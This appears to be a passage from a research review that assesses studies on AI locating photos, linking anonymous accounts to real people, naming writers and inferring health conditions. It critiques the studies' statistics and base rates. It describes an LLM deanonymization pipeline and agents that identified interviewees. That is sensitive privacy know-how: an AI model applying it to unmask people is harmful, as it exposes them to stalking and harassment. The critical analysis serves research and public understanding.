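Companies also sell tools built to locate photographs, such as GeoSpy and Raven. Ma and colleagues write that GeoSpy accurately determines locations and explains its reasoning, but they cite only the product's own site and give no measurements. None of the benchmarks above tested GeoSpy or Raven, so they provide no independent accuracy figures for either.

Wu and colleagues tested another commercial product, GeoSeer, on their pictures without landmarks. It named the right city 31% of the time, compared with 51% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a simple prompt. So a paid tool is not necessarily better than a general chatbot, but one product's result is weak evidence about the others.

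A tool that matches pictures against its own database of street imagery could do much better in a city the database covers well, and much worse elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues' results show that such systems depend strongly on what is in the database. A seller quoting an accuracy figure would need to state which cities it covers, how close a guess must be to count as correct, and whether the database included the test pictures or others by the same photographers. Any buyer, including a police force, could check the tool's accuracy fairly cheaply by photographing 100 ordinary streets and seeing how many it places correctly.

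### The place in the picture and the person's home

A correct location is where the camera was, which may not be where the photographer lives. McAfee's test consisted entirely of travel pictures, most of which were presumably taken away from home. A picture of Tulum suggests that someone has been to Mexico, but it doesn't show whether they are there now, because people post pictures days or years later. In McAfee's survey of 1,000 American adults, 22% admitted to sharing travel plans in real time. A phone's location records, by contrast, have a time attached to every point and include where the phone is at night as well as on holiday.

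The pictures people publish are also not a random sample of where they spend their time. Ma and colleagues cite an analysis of 36,000 photographs from a phone app that found people often decided whether to make a picture public based on where they took it, and considered some places more private than others. Home is probably one of the more private places.

Homes are hard to locate even when people photograph them. In Wang, Shao and Kim's test, residential areas and natural scenery were the hardest places to locate within 1 km, because one apartment block looks much like another. Landmarks were the easiest, but they are the least useful for finding where someone lives.

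A single picture can still reveal a home if it shows a street sign from the front window, or if the caption mentions moving in, but it would more often take several. Wang, Li and colleagues describe a man who worked out where a Japanese idol lived from a series of selfies she had posted, and then assaulted her. The benchmarks above score one picture at a time, so they don't measure how well a model would do with a series.

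## Linking an anonymous account to a person

In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues concluded that writing under a pseudonym no longer gives people meaningful protection online. Their argument is mostly about the effort needed to identify someone. A patient investigator could always collect the small facts that someone reveals over years of posting and look for a person who fits them all, but few accounts were worth the hours this took. Software that does the same work across a whole forum removes that protection. The experiments show that language models can often do this work. They are much weaker evidence about how well the models identify people who are trying to hide, and about how many wrong names they produce when most of the people sought are not among the candidates.

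### From posts to a match

Lermen and colleagues built a matching system with four stages, called extract, search, reason and calibrate. A language model extracts a short summary of each user from their posts, with facts such as a city, a job and hobbies. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries get similar lists, and searches for the candidates whose lists are closest to that of the person sought. A language model then reasons about this shortlist and picks the best match. The system calibrates by giving each match a confidence score and dropping matches that score below a threshold.

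The basic approach comes from Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov's 2008 attack on Netflix's anonymised film ratings, which needed data already in tables. A language model can produce such data from ordinary writing. An earlier system, AutoProfiler, also extracted facts from posts automatically, but its developers then searched LinkedIn by hand. Lermen and colleagues used an adapted version of the Netflix attack as their baseline.

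They ran three large matching tests. One used 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from the forum Hacker News. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts, then had the system look for each person's account among about 89,000. In this test the attacker knows the name and wants the account, as a stalker might. Their test of a web-searching agent went the other way, starting from 338 Hacker News accounts and looking for the names behind them (226 right, 25 wrong).

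Another test built two profiles for each of 9,781 Reddit users who discuss films, one from their posts in r/movies and one from their posts in five smaller film forums. The profiles contained only film titles, estimated ratings, dates and opinions. The last test split the histories of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later half, removed a year of comments in between, and looked for each later half among 10,000 candidates.

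| Test | People sought | Candidate pool | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Baseline at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 987 | 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| r/movies to smaller film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Earlier to later Reddit history | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |

The LinkedIn result depends mostly on the reasoning stage, as search alone reached only 4.4% recall at 99% precision. The baseline's 0.1% recall represents one person, but the baseline was weak because Lermen and colleagues had to reduce careers to 332 yes-or-no attributes to use a method designed for film ratings. The film test is a fairer comparison because both methods used the same extracted reviews, and the language model's lead there is much smaller.

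Recall at 99% precision also depends on very few mistakes. In the LinkedIn test, 45.1% recall means 445 correct matches, which allows only four wrong ones. A fifth wrong match with a high confidence score would force the threshold up and exclude many correct matches. This may explain why the same paper's analysis of pool size gives 33.0% for what appears to be the same test.

The film result depended heavily on how many films a user had mentioned in both places. At 90% precision, the system found 3% of the users who had mentioned only one, a group that made up nearly half of all users, and 48% of the 241 who had mentioned ten or more. Lermen and colleagues had already excluded everyone with no film in common.

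The split histories gave the highest recall at 90% precision, but they are the least like a real second account. Each user had been active for at least three years, with at least 100 comments in each half, and had no reason to behave differently between the halves. A person who opens a second account to discuss an illness or an employer would probably avoid the forums and hobbies that point to the first. The 38.4% recall at 99% precision also depends on ranking all 5,000 proposed matches against each other, which an attacker looking for one person can't do. Without that step, recall was 20.3%.

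### People who weren't hiding

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to their real names are easier to find than most pseudonymous users. They edited out usernames, personal websites and code repositories but kept universities, colleagues' names, local businesses and technical skills. Someone worried about exposure would have left out many of the details that remained.

Recall varied widely even among people who had made themselves identifiable. The web-searching agent found 67% of the Hacker News users. On Reddit it found 13 of 25 academics whose usernames revealed their names (52%), and 9 of 36 people who had posted their LinkedIn pages for résumé advice (25%). Lermen and colleagues suggest that the career posts had fewer distinctive details.

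Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still carry over to people who hide. Even if it does, precision falls when the system finds fewer right matches. The LinkedIn test produced about 445 right matches and four wrong ones. If the system still named four wrong people per 987 but found only a tenth as many right ones, because the people sought were more careful, precision would fall from 99% to about 92%. If it found a hundredth as many, about half of its matches would be wrong.

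It is also doubtful that the rate carries over. The agent named the wrong person for 7% of the Hacker News users, 20% of the Reddit academics and 3% of the career posters. The Reddit groups are so small that chance could explain much of the difference, but the figures don't show a constant rate. This evidence is only indirect, because the agent is a different system from the one in the matching tests.

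*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tests how calibration changes when models have less evidence, by asking them to identify people from interviews with and without web search. Two models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, became more cautious without search, and more than 93% of their high-confidence answers were still right. DeepSeek-V4 Flash did not become more cautious, and the share of its "very high" confidence answers that were right fell from 99% with search to 55% without. When Wen and Li replaced some of the identifying details with plausible false ones, average accuracy halved, but several models dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors. Planting false details may therefore not always make an attacker abstain.

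The claim that wrong guesses stay rare holds for some models but not others. An attacker could test a model on people whose identities are known, but would have to assume that it performs the same way on people who hide theirs.

### When the person isn't in the pool

In all three matching tests, every person sought had a match among the candidates. In practice, an investigator who looks for a LinkedIn user on Hacker News often won't know whether that person has an account there at all. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this:

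Precision(π) = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR).

Here π is the share of people sought who have a match in the pool. Among people who have a match, the true positive rate (TPR, the same as recall) is the share the system matches correctly, and the false match rate (FMR) is the share it matches to someone else. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of people without a match whom the system matches to someone anyway. The appendix correctly derives the formula by dividing the correct guesses by all guesses.

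Suppose a system finds the right match for 45% of the people who have one, picks the wrong candidate for another 0.5% of them, and names someone for 1% of the people who have no match. Only the 45% resembles a figure from the paper; the other rates are illustrative. If the system looks for 10,000 people who all have a match (π = 1), it makes 4,500 right matches and 50 wrong ones, so its precision is 99%. If only 100 of the 10,000 have a match (π = 0.01), it makes 45 right matches and an average of 99.5 wrong ones, 99 of them for people who have no match, so its precision is 31%.

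Detectors of rare traits have the same base-rate problem. To regain 90% precision with the same recall, the linking system could wrongly name someone for only about one in 2,200 of the people without a match.

### One in 10,000

Lermen and colleagues write that their attack keeps a recall of at least 9% at 90% precision even when only one person in 10,000 has a match, far below π = 0.01. This would be important because someone could run a huge list of names against a forum and trust most of the matches.

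If a system searched for 10 million people and only 1,000 of them had a match, 9% recall would give 90 correct matches, and 90% precision would allow only 10 wrong ones. The system could therefore name somebody for only about one in a million of the 9,999,000 people without a match. Lermen and colleagues tested 5,000 people without a match. If the system had named somebody for just one of them, the measured rate would have been 200 per million, and the formula would have given a precision of about 4%.

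The formula can therefore give 90% only at a threshold that let through none of the 5,000. With FPIR at zero, the last term disappears and π cancels out:

Precision = TPR / (TPR + FMR).

The curve in the paper levels off at about 9% recall as matches become rarer because 9% is, in effect, the share of people with a match who scored above the highest-scoring of the 5,000 without one. The same calculation would still give 9% recall if one person in a billion had a match.

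But a rate of zero in 5,000 cases doesn't mean zero in millions. If the threshold is set just above the highest of 5,000 scores, the next person without a match has about a one in 5,000 chance of scoring above it. In the search for 10 million people, that means about 2,000 wrong matches alongside the 90 right ones. The true rate could be lower or higher. Showing with reasonable confidence that it is as low as one in a million would require testing about three million people without a match and finding no errors.

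With a false-positive rate of one in 5,000, the system would reach 9% recall at 90% precision when about one person in 50 has a match. That capability is still worrying, but the condition is 200 times less demanding than the one claimed. If only one person in 10,000 had a match, a reported match would raise the chance that the person is the right one from 0.01% to about 4%. An investigator could follow up such a lead, but it would be far too weak to justify naming anyone in public.

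The appendix adds another reason for doubt. Lermen and colleagues ran this test without their best confidence measure, because it compares the people sought with each other and does not fit the formula. The remaining measure seems to be the similarity between two summaries. The appendix reports that sorting people by this score is barely better than random order at separating those with a match from those without. But if 9% of the people with a match had outscored everyone without one, the top 450 places would have held only people with a match, which is far from random order. Choosing the candidate by reasoning instead of taking the most similar one may account for some of the conflict. Lermen and colleagues do warn that their estimates vary a lot when π is small, and they call the general conclusion a conjecture.

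### From 89,000 candidates to a million

A person is harder to identify in a larger pool of candidates, because more people in it happen to resemble them. Researchers have used pools of very different sizes, so their scores are hard to compare. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) lists authorship datasets that range from 62 film reviewers, with 1,000 reviews each, to a million Reddit users.

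Lermen and colleagues measured the effect by shrinking the Hacker News pool. The figures below are recall at 90% precision, and the last row is extrapolated.

| Candidates | Search and reasoning | Search alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| 1,000,000 (extrapolated) | 45.1% | 12.1% |

The full system loses about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase in the pool, and Lermen and colleagues extended that trend in a straight line to estimate 45% for a million candidates. The estimate is reasonable for people like those in the test, because going from 89,000 to a million is only about an elevenfold increase and the trend had been steady across four steps of about that size. Their estimate for Reddit, 35% at a million, is shakier because it relies on three measurements, and a million is a hundred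 times the largest pool measured. They advise reading it with large margins of error.

Both extrapolations assume that everyone has a match, while the test of rare matches used only 10,000 candidates. An internet-wide search would have a huge pool and few true matches, and no experiment combined these conditions. Each condition would probably make the other's effect worse, because someone with no match is more likely to have a close lookalike among a million people than among 10,000.

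### What the press reported

Soon after the paper appeared, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization*, quoted the researchers' summary that models can work out where someone lives and what they do "from a handful of comments", then search for them on the web. The first part of that claim is consistent with the tests of attribute inference on Reddit profiles, which averaged 11 comments. But the searches for a person mostly used far more, such as a user's whole activity on Hacker News or at least 100 comments on each side of a split Reddit history.

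In March, the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop quoted Daniel Paleka, one of the researchers, as saying that people can no longer rely on the fact that nobody will spend hours or days investigating them. His claim is narrower than the paper's conclusion, and the experiments support it better. CyberScoop also reported that the people identified had not been trying to protect their privacy.

News sites gave less weight to that caveat when they returned to the paper in the autumn. In October, GenK's *Trí tuệ nhân tạo hiện có thể dễ dàng bóc trần* (2026) told Vietnamese readers that AI could easily unmask anonymous accounts for less than the price of a cup of coffee. The price is roughly right for one attempt, but the agent failed to name the right person for a third of even the easy Hacker News accounts. In November, aDeM0Ri's *IA descubre quién está detrás de una cuenta anónima*, an article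 on a small Spanish-language site, opened by telling readers that their anonymous account was no longer anonymous. It reported 68% recall at 90% precision for matching Hacker News with LinkedIn. The paper's abstract says "up to 68%", but in that test the system reached this figure only with a pool of 1,000. With all 89,000 accounts, recall was about 55%.

Only one of the paper's experiments tried to name people whose identities the researchers did not already know.

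### Interviews with the names removed

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals, 125 of them scientists, about how they use AI at work. Anthropic had removed some identifying details. Within weeks, Li (2026) reported in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* that an agent with web search could match some of the scientists' interviews to published research.

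A language model first picked out 24 interviews that seemed to mention a published project. An agent then searched for each publication and rated its confidence in the match. It rated seven matches "very high", and Li checked each by comparing the interview with the publication. In six, the two agreed on details such as the method, timeline and team make-up. Li rejected the seventh because the project was probably still under review, although the agent had found earlier papers by mostly the same group.

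Finding an interviewee's paper doesn't always identify the interviewee, because a paper may have many authors. Li says only some of the six matches, such as a thesis with a single author, identified the interviewee uniquely. Lermen and colleagues nevertheless describe Li's result as six recovered identities.

Their own agent tried to identify 33 of the 125 scientists and named 11. They judged nine of the names correct and rejected two because the interview contradicted the academic's profile. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, confirmed six identifications from the same interviews, but could not tell whether these were the same six people Li had found. Wen and Li later tried to identify the people in all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches.

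These percentages depend heavily on the denominator. Nine of 33 is 27%, nine of 125 is 7%, and 43 of 1,250 is 3.4%. The smaller figures are closer to the risk for a typical participant. Scientists who discuss a published project are easy to find because a paper describes the same project in detail, whereas most office workers have nothing comparable online.

Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of right answers, so all of these counts depend on researchers judging their own matches. They could have accepted a false match that happened to fit well, but false matches seem unlikely to make up most of the counts because the shared details were so specific. Some correct matches may also have gone unconfirmed. All three independent attempts to identify scientists from their interviews found that a small number are identifiable. Nobody can repeat the large matching tests in the same way, because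 Lermen and colleagues kept their data and code private to prevent misuse.

Li told Anthropic about the problem the day after the release. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to publication and had been advised not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described the removal of details as a courtesy, "not a privacy safeguard". But the script for the general workforce interviews included an assurance that nothing people shared would be personally attributed to them.

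Wen and Li built a test using 822 people whose identities were known. Each had introduced themselves in r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people invite questions about their lives and jobs, and had linked to a web page about themselves. A language model used facts from those pages to write a fictional interview with each person, and the researchers removed names and other direct identifiers. The five best set-ups named the right person 47% to 48% of the time. The six strongest set-ups with web search were right in 89% to 97% of the answers they marked as high confidence.

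That accuracy is about 14 times the 3.4% from the real interviews, and the test's design explains much of the gap. Everyone in the test had a public web page, and the invented interviews repeated or hinted at about half of the facts drawn from it. The agent therefore had a partial paraphrase of a page that certainly existed, and had to find that page. Readers could not tell the invented interviews from real ones, but this shows only that the invented ones sound natural. The test is more useful for comparing models and defences than for estimating how many real participants are identifiable.

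### Records that were harder to trace

Ko and colleagues had an agent try to identify 40 users from the search histories that AOL released in 2006, and they could confirm the names it produced for ten. They had picked the 40 from about 1.6 million histories because those users' searches kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests, so the result can't be applied to ordinary users.

Ko and colleagues also gave the agent 30 ChatGPT conversations with names, email addresses and file paths masked. It identified one person, but most of the conversations supported only a broad description, such as a field and a region. The researchers could confirm the match only because the logs came from their own group, which had at most 12 possible users. They say such case studies can't establish how often people are identifiable in practice.

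In a repeat of the Netflix attack, agents looked for a person among 1,000 users using a few slightly inaccurate ratings. With only two ratings, GPT-5 found 79% of people, compared with 56% to 60% for the older method and 53% for Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, GPT-5 found 99% and the older method found 98% to 99%. A language model can therefore improve little on the older method when there are enough data and they are already in a table.

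In a 2024 study by Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, cited by Lermen and colleagues, language models often identified the subjects of Wikipedia articles, but even the best struggled with anonymised court rulings. People with Wikipedia articles are well known, and their biographies are probably in the training data. Neither is true of most people who go to court. The models in the study are now old, and an agent that can search news reports might do better. Still, the study is good evidence that a detailed account of someone's life isn't enough to identify them if the public record contains nothing to match it with.

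### What a model already knows

That contrast raises the question of whether models find people by reasoning about clues or by recalling training data. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most models were trained on Reddit and Hacker News posts but not on LinkedIn profiles. They argue that memory can't be the whole explanation, because their system did better when the model reasoned for longer.

Newer evidence weakens this argument, because longer reasoning also improves models' recall. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) asked models to name the author of a single text without web search, a list of candidates or writing samples. On comments by Reddit users whom Claude Fable 5.2 rated as only slightly familiar, accuracy rose from 8% with the least reasoning to 38% with the most. For users it rated as very familiar,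 accuracy stayed at 88% to 90%. Wen and Li also found that three models identified 15% to 28% of their interviewees with web search turned off.

Memory probably doesn't explain the matching results by itself, since a model would have to recall that a particular forum user and a particular LinkedIn profile belong to the same person. But it may contribute, so the results may not apply to people who have written little online or whose forums are not in the training data. Lermen and colleagues respond that this is little comfort, because the training data includes many social media sites.

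### Naming the writer of a single text

People identified writers by their style long before language models existed. Older methods count features such as common function words and usually need writing samples from every suspect. Lermen and colleagues relied on what people say and left style for future work. The test Desai and colleagues published in December 2026 doesn't require anyone to supply samples, because the model has already memorised some.

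Their best evidence comes from 15,136 reviews that 3,342 reviewers wrote for the 2020 edition of ICML, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had ever been public, so no model could have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, got 49% right, GPT-6.1 Sol 22% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5%. When the researchers gave Fable the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, which an attacker would easily find, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so the highest possible score was 84%.

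Reviewers at a large machine-learning conference have usually published many papers, which makes them much more recognisable than most people. In a test on Reddit, the researchers collected recent comments and asked Fable for the username behind each. It was right for 31% overall, but accuracy varied greatly with how much the person had posted in that forum over the previous year.

| Writers | Fable 5.2's accuracy |
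|---|---|
| Reddit users with no other posts in the forum that year | 2% |
| Reddit users with 1 to 50 posts | 13% |
| Reddit users with more than 500 posts | 69% |
| Fiction writers with no profile on the book site Goodreads | 4% |
| Fiction writers with more than 10,000 Goodreads ratings | 100% |

The best predictor of success was the model's own rating of how familiar a name was, which it gave beforehand. Fable got 93% of comments by the most familiar users right in all five runs, but only 0.4% of comments by unfamiliar users.

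Matching a comment to a username also doesn't reveal the person's name. Desai and colleagues tested comments that people had posted under their usual accounts, in forums where many of them were regulars. The model would have had fewer clues if the same people had written about something else from a throwaway account, but the study didn't test that. Accuracy varied widely by forum. The model traced 79% of comments in r/cpp, a programming forum, to the right user, compared with 13% in r/AskAnthropology.

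Fable's stated confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. On the public texts, it was right 27% of the time overall, but 87% of the time when its stated confidence was at least 25%, as it was for a quarter of its answers. It named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more in only 0.3% of its answers. Unlike the matching tests by Lermen and colleagues, these figures include many writers whom the model had no chance of naming, so they already count its wrong guesses about those writers. But well-known writers are probably more common in this sample than among people online generally, so its confident answers would probably be less reliable on random posts.

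It is hard to say how much of this accuracy comes from recognizing writing style. Accuracy was 80% on reviews that cited the reviewer's own papers and 17% on other reviews. For 34 recent papers, Opus 5.5 named one of the authors 12% of the time from keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. A good part of the accuracy therefore comes from knowing who works on what. But when another model reworded a set of private peer reviews and kept their meaning, accuracy fell from about 41% to 15%, so the wording must matter too. Rewording protected Reddit users much less, lowering Opus 5.5's accuracy only from 17% to 10%.

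Models can also imitate the writing style of people they recognise. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and a forum and had it write two comments in that person's style. The model then attributed at least one of the imitations to the real user for 74 of the 166 accounts that it knew and had already identified from real comments. A confident attribution can therefore be wrong if somebody has forged the user's style, and the study's error rates don't include that case.

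## Health conditions inferred from posts, images and recordings

Researchers can often check a guess about a forum user's city or name against a public profile, but they rarely see the medical records that would confirm a diagnosis. Many studies of health inference therefore score their guesses against something easier to collect. Their results depend on how well that substitute matches the illness, and on any other differences between the ill and healthy people in the data.

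A typical study gathers posts, scans or recordings from people with and without a condition, then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. A language model can judge someone's text without this training, but researchers still need both groups to measure its accuracy. They may report sensitivity, also called recall, and specificity, the share of people without the condition whom the system correctly classifies as not having it. Many report the AUC, as the studies of faces did. Here it is the share of pairs of one ill and one healthy person in which the system gives the ill person the higher score, and guessing gets 0.5.

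### What stands in for a diagnosis

The easiest substitute for a diagnosis is to count everyone who follows a schizophrenia charity or posts in r/Depression as a patient, though relatives, nurses and campaigners do these things too. A post saying "I have depression" is stronger evidence, but researchers usually can't check it, and it can go out of date. *Then and Now* (2022) points out that datasets attach one such statement to posts from periods of varying length, so a person who has recovered may still count as ill. A questionnaire measures symptoms but doesn't diagnose an illness. A clinician's assessment is the best evidence available, but it is expensive, and privacy rules often prevent hospitals from sharing it.

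*Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025) notes that researchers have no ready supply of clinically confirmed cases linked to social media feeds, which helps explain why some studies still assume a diagnosis from forum membership or self-declaration. *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025) objects to this practice because earlier work found that neither indicator matches clinical data well.

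The comparison group also contains labeling errors. *Large Language Model in Automatic Depression Detection* (Ling and Chorney, 2026) reports that up to 63.6% of depression cases go undiagnosed. A "healthy" group of people who never mentioned depression will therefore include some who have it, and a model that correctly identifies them will be marked wrong.

### Twitter users and real patients

Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, measured how much these substitutes for a diagnosis distort the results. They trained three classifiers to recognise schizophrenia from tweets, each with a different substitute. The first was trained on followers of a support organisation for people with schizophrenia and their carers, and the second on users who had written that they had been diagnosed. The third was trained on users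 whose statements two psychiatrists judged genuine after also reading the ten posts before and after each one. All three classifiers used common words and phrases, plus categories such as anger and anxiety.

Each of the three classifiers did well on Twitter users similar to those it was trained on. Ernala and colleagues then tested them on 20 people with clinically diagnosed schizophrenia and 9 whom clinicians had found healthy. For comparison, they trained a fourth classifier on 68 other patients and 46 other healthy people.

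| The classifier learned from | AUC on similar people | AUC on the 29 | Patients flagged, of 20 | Healthy people cleared, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 861 followers of the support organisation | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 4 |
| 412 users who declared a diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 2 |
| 153 users whose declaration psychiatrists accepted | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 1 |
| 68 patients | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 8 |

The classifier with the best score on its own kind of data did worst on the patients. Its AUC of 0.20 was far below the 0.50 expected from guessing. In four out of five pairs of a patient and a healthy person, the healthy person got the higher score. The classifier had learned to recognise people who discuss mental health as a cause. It treated words such as "stigma", "illness" and "thanks" as signs of schizophrenia and swearing as a sign of health, and it missed a patient who swore a lot. Flagging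 everyone would have been correct for 20 of the 29 people (69%), while the three Twitter classifiers were correct for 21%, 48% and 55%.

The Twitter scores were also inflated because Ernala and colleagues had removed anyone who mentioned schizophrenia from the Twitter comparison groups. Any mention of the illness therefore showed that a user was not in a comparison group.

But the drop probably makes the substitutes look worse than they are. The three classifiers were trained on tweets, whereas 99% of the posts by the patients and healthy volunteers came from Facebook. The fourth was trained on the same mix of posts it was tested on. It may also have benefited from a difference unrelated to illness, because 73 of the 88 patients in the study supplied Facebook archives, compared with 32 of the 55 healthy volunteers. The rest supplied Twitter archives. Labelling every Facebook user a patient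 would give an AUC of about 0.62. The 0.82 is also a rough estimate, because the test included only 29 people.

Classifiers can perform worse on a new platform even when the condition and the kind of label stay the same. Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, trained classifiers to detect depression on several platforms and found a substantial loss in performance when they moved a classifier from one to another. They also found confounds that can make such classifiers look better than they are.

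### Language models and depression

The older classifiers handled context poorly. One flagged a healthy person who had joked about using a phone in day mode "because I am mentally ill". A current language model would probably recognise the joke, but interpreting posts better doesn't correct inaccurate labels in a study's data, and recent studies still differ greatly in what they count as depression.

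Lee, Han and Woo (2026), in *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, used 186 interview transcripts to predict people's scores on the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 24. The predictions were off by 2.91 points on average. Clinicians commonly treat a score of 10 as the threshold for probable depression, so an error of that size could misclassify many people who score near 10.

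An interview also contains much more evidence about a person's health than posts about football do. In the extreme case, the model reads the same answers that were used to produce the score, so it only repeats the scoring. *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025) criticizes such evaluations as "criterion contaminated", meaning that the material given to the model already contains what it is supposed to predict. Such results don't show what a model could infer from someone's ordinary writing.

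Language models detect depression and suicide risk less accurately when everyone they assess is a psychiatric patient. In *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide*, Lho and colleagues tested models on sentences that hospital patients had completed about themselves and others. The AUC was about 0.7 for both clinically significant depression and high suicide risk. A model missed one depressed patient who had tried to present a positive self-image and another who had given superficial answers. People also have reason to present themselves positively or superficially in public posts.

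*Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, a systematic review from October 2026, gives more detail on the same study. For depression, a classifier trained on the models' numerical representations of the text scored 0.841, compared with 0.720 for a language model given no examples. For suicide risk, the two scored about the same (0.724 and 0.731).

Here too, models perform better when they can abstain from uncertain cases. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DepressLLM*, built a language model to detect depression from people's narratives. Its AUC was 0.789 over all cases and 0.904 over those where its confidence was above 0.95. The second figure excludes the less confident cases, which may include most of the difficult ones. Psychiatrists who reviewed the model's high-confidence mistakes found weaknesses in both the model and the data.

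*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) concludes that a rating depends more on who or what gives it than on the person rated. If so, a good result with one model is weak evidence that another will do as well. *Large Language Models for Cardiovascular Disease, Cancer, and Mental Disorders*, a review of earlier reviews, found accuracies from 50% to 97% across 31 studies of depression. The highest-scoring studies used sources as different as tweets and clinical interviews, so 97% should not be taken as the general accuracy of language models at detecting depression.

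### Precision at the real rate of depression

The share of people flagged by a system who are ill depends on its sensitivity, its specificity and the base rate of the illness. The October 2026 review describes a study by Shin and colleagues that used a language model to detect depression from personal diaries. Without fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), the model's sensitivity was 92.9%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 84.4%, so its specificity was about 75.9%. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was 90.2% and its specificity was 95.5%.

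Ling and Chorney report that over 280 million people have depression, which is about 3.5% of a world population of eight billion. At that rate, 350 of 10,000 people would have depression. The model without fine-tuning would flag 325 of them, along with 2,326 of the 9,650 who don't have it, for a precision of 12%.

The table repeats the sum for other base rates. The last column is a ceiling, calculated as if the fine-tuned model caught every case.

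| Share of people with depression | Precision without fine-tuning | Highest possible precision with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 96% |
| 10% | 30% | 71% |
| 3.5% | 12% | 45% |

Rates are higher in some groups than worldwide, so the middle row may be more accurate for some of them. But all three rows assume that the model would do as well on other people's writing as it did on the study's diaries, and experience with Twitter and Facebook suggests that it would do worse.

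The review presents the diary result as support for screening people's everyday writing with a suitably trained model. That is reasonable if a clinician talks to everyone the model flags. Even the version without fine-tuning would miss only 25 of the 350 depressed people, and a person it cleared would have about a one in 300 chance of being depressed. The 90.2% accuracy is a poor guide for anyone acting on the flag alone, because always answering "not depressed" would be 96.5% accurate at the worldwide rate of depression. Moon and colleagues made the bolder claim that systems like theirs can enable earlier diagnosis, but their model's AUC of 0.789 supports earlier referral at most.

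### The scanner and the hospital

Medical images often have better labels, because a radiologist or a laboratory has established who is ill, but they also carry traces of how the hospital made them. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. They found that a network could learn which hospital an X-ray came from and use that to predict disease, which made its performance inconsistent at new hospitals.

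In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained models on 17,587 hip X-rays to predict fractures, five patient traits and 14 details of how the hospital had handled the scan. From the image alone, the models identified the type of scanner with an AUC of 1.00. They detected whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUC 0.79) about as well as the fracture itself (0.78).

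Hospital details alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the picture did not improve the prediction. The details are presumably informative because staff treat patients with suspected fractures differently.

Badgeley and colleagues built new test sets from the same X-rays to see what the image model had learned. Each set contained 207 X-rays with a fracture and about as many without one. With each new set, they chose X-rays without fractures that resembled the fracture X-rays in more ways.

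| The two groups resembled each other in | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All five patient traits, including weight, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Patient traits and hospital details | 0.52 |

The final score is no better than guessing. The network had been identifying the kind of patient who breaks a hip and the kind of scan that hospital staff order for such patients. The break itself may have been hard to detect because the network used whole X-rays shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels.

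Matching does not always lower a detector's score. When Badgeley and colleagues ran the same kind of test on another team's fracture detector, its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. They had fewer details to match on this time, so the test was less strict, but the unchanged score is still good evidence that the detector finds fractures.

Many early systems for detecting COVID-19 learned from chest X-rays in which the positive and negative images came from different places. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset. Its 408 positive X-rays came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and its 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. A system could therefore tell positive from negative X-rays by differences between the sources, such as an arrow that a journal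 had added.

The networks did well on unseen X-rays from the sources they were trained on but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then edited individual X-rays to find out why. X-rays have a small marker that shows the left or right side of the body, and its style differed between the sources. When they pasted the marker from a positive X-ray onto a negative one, the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

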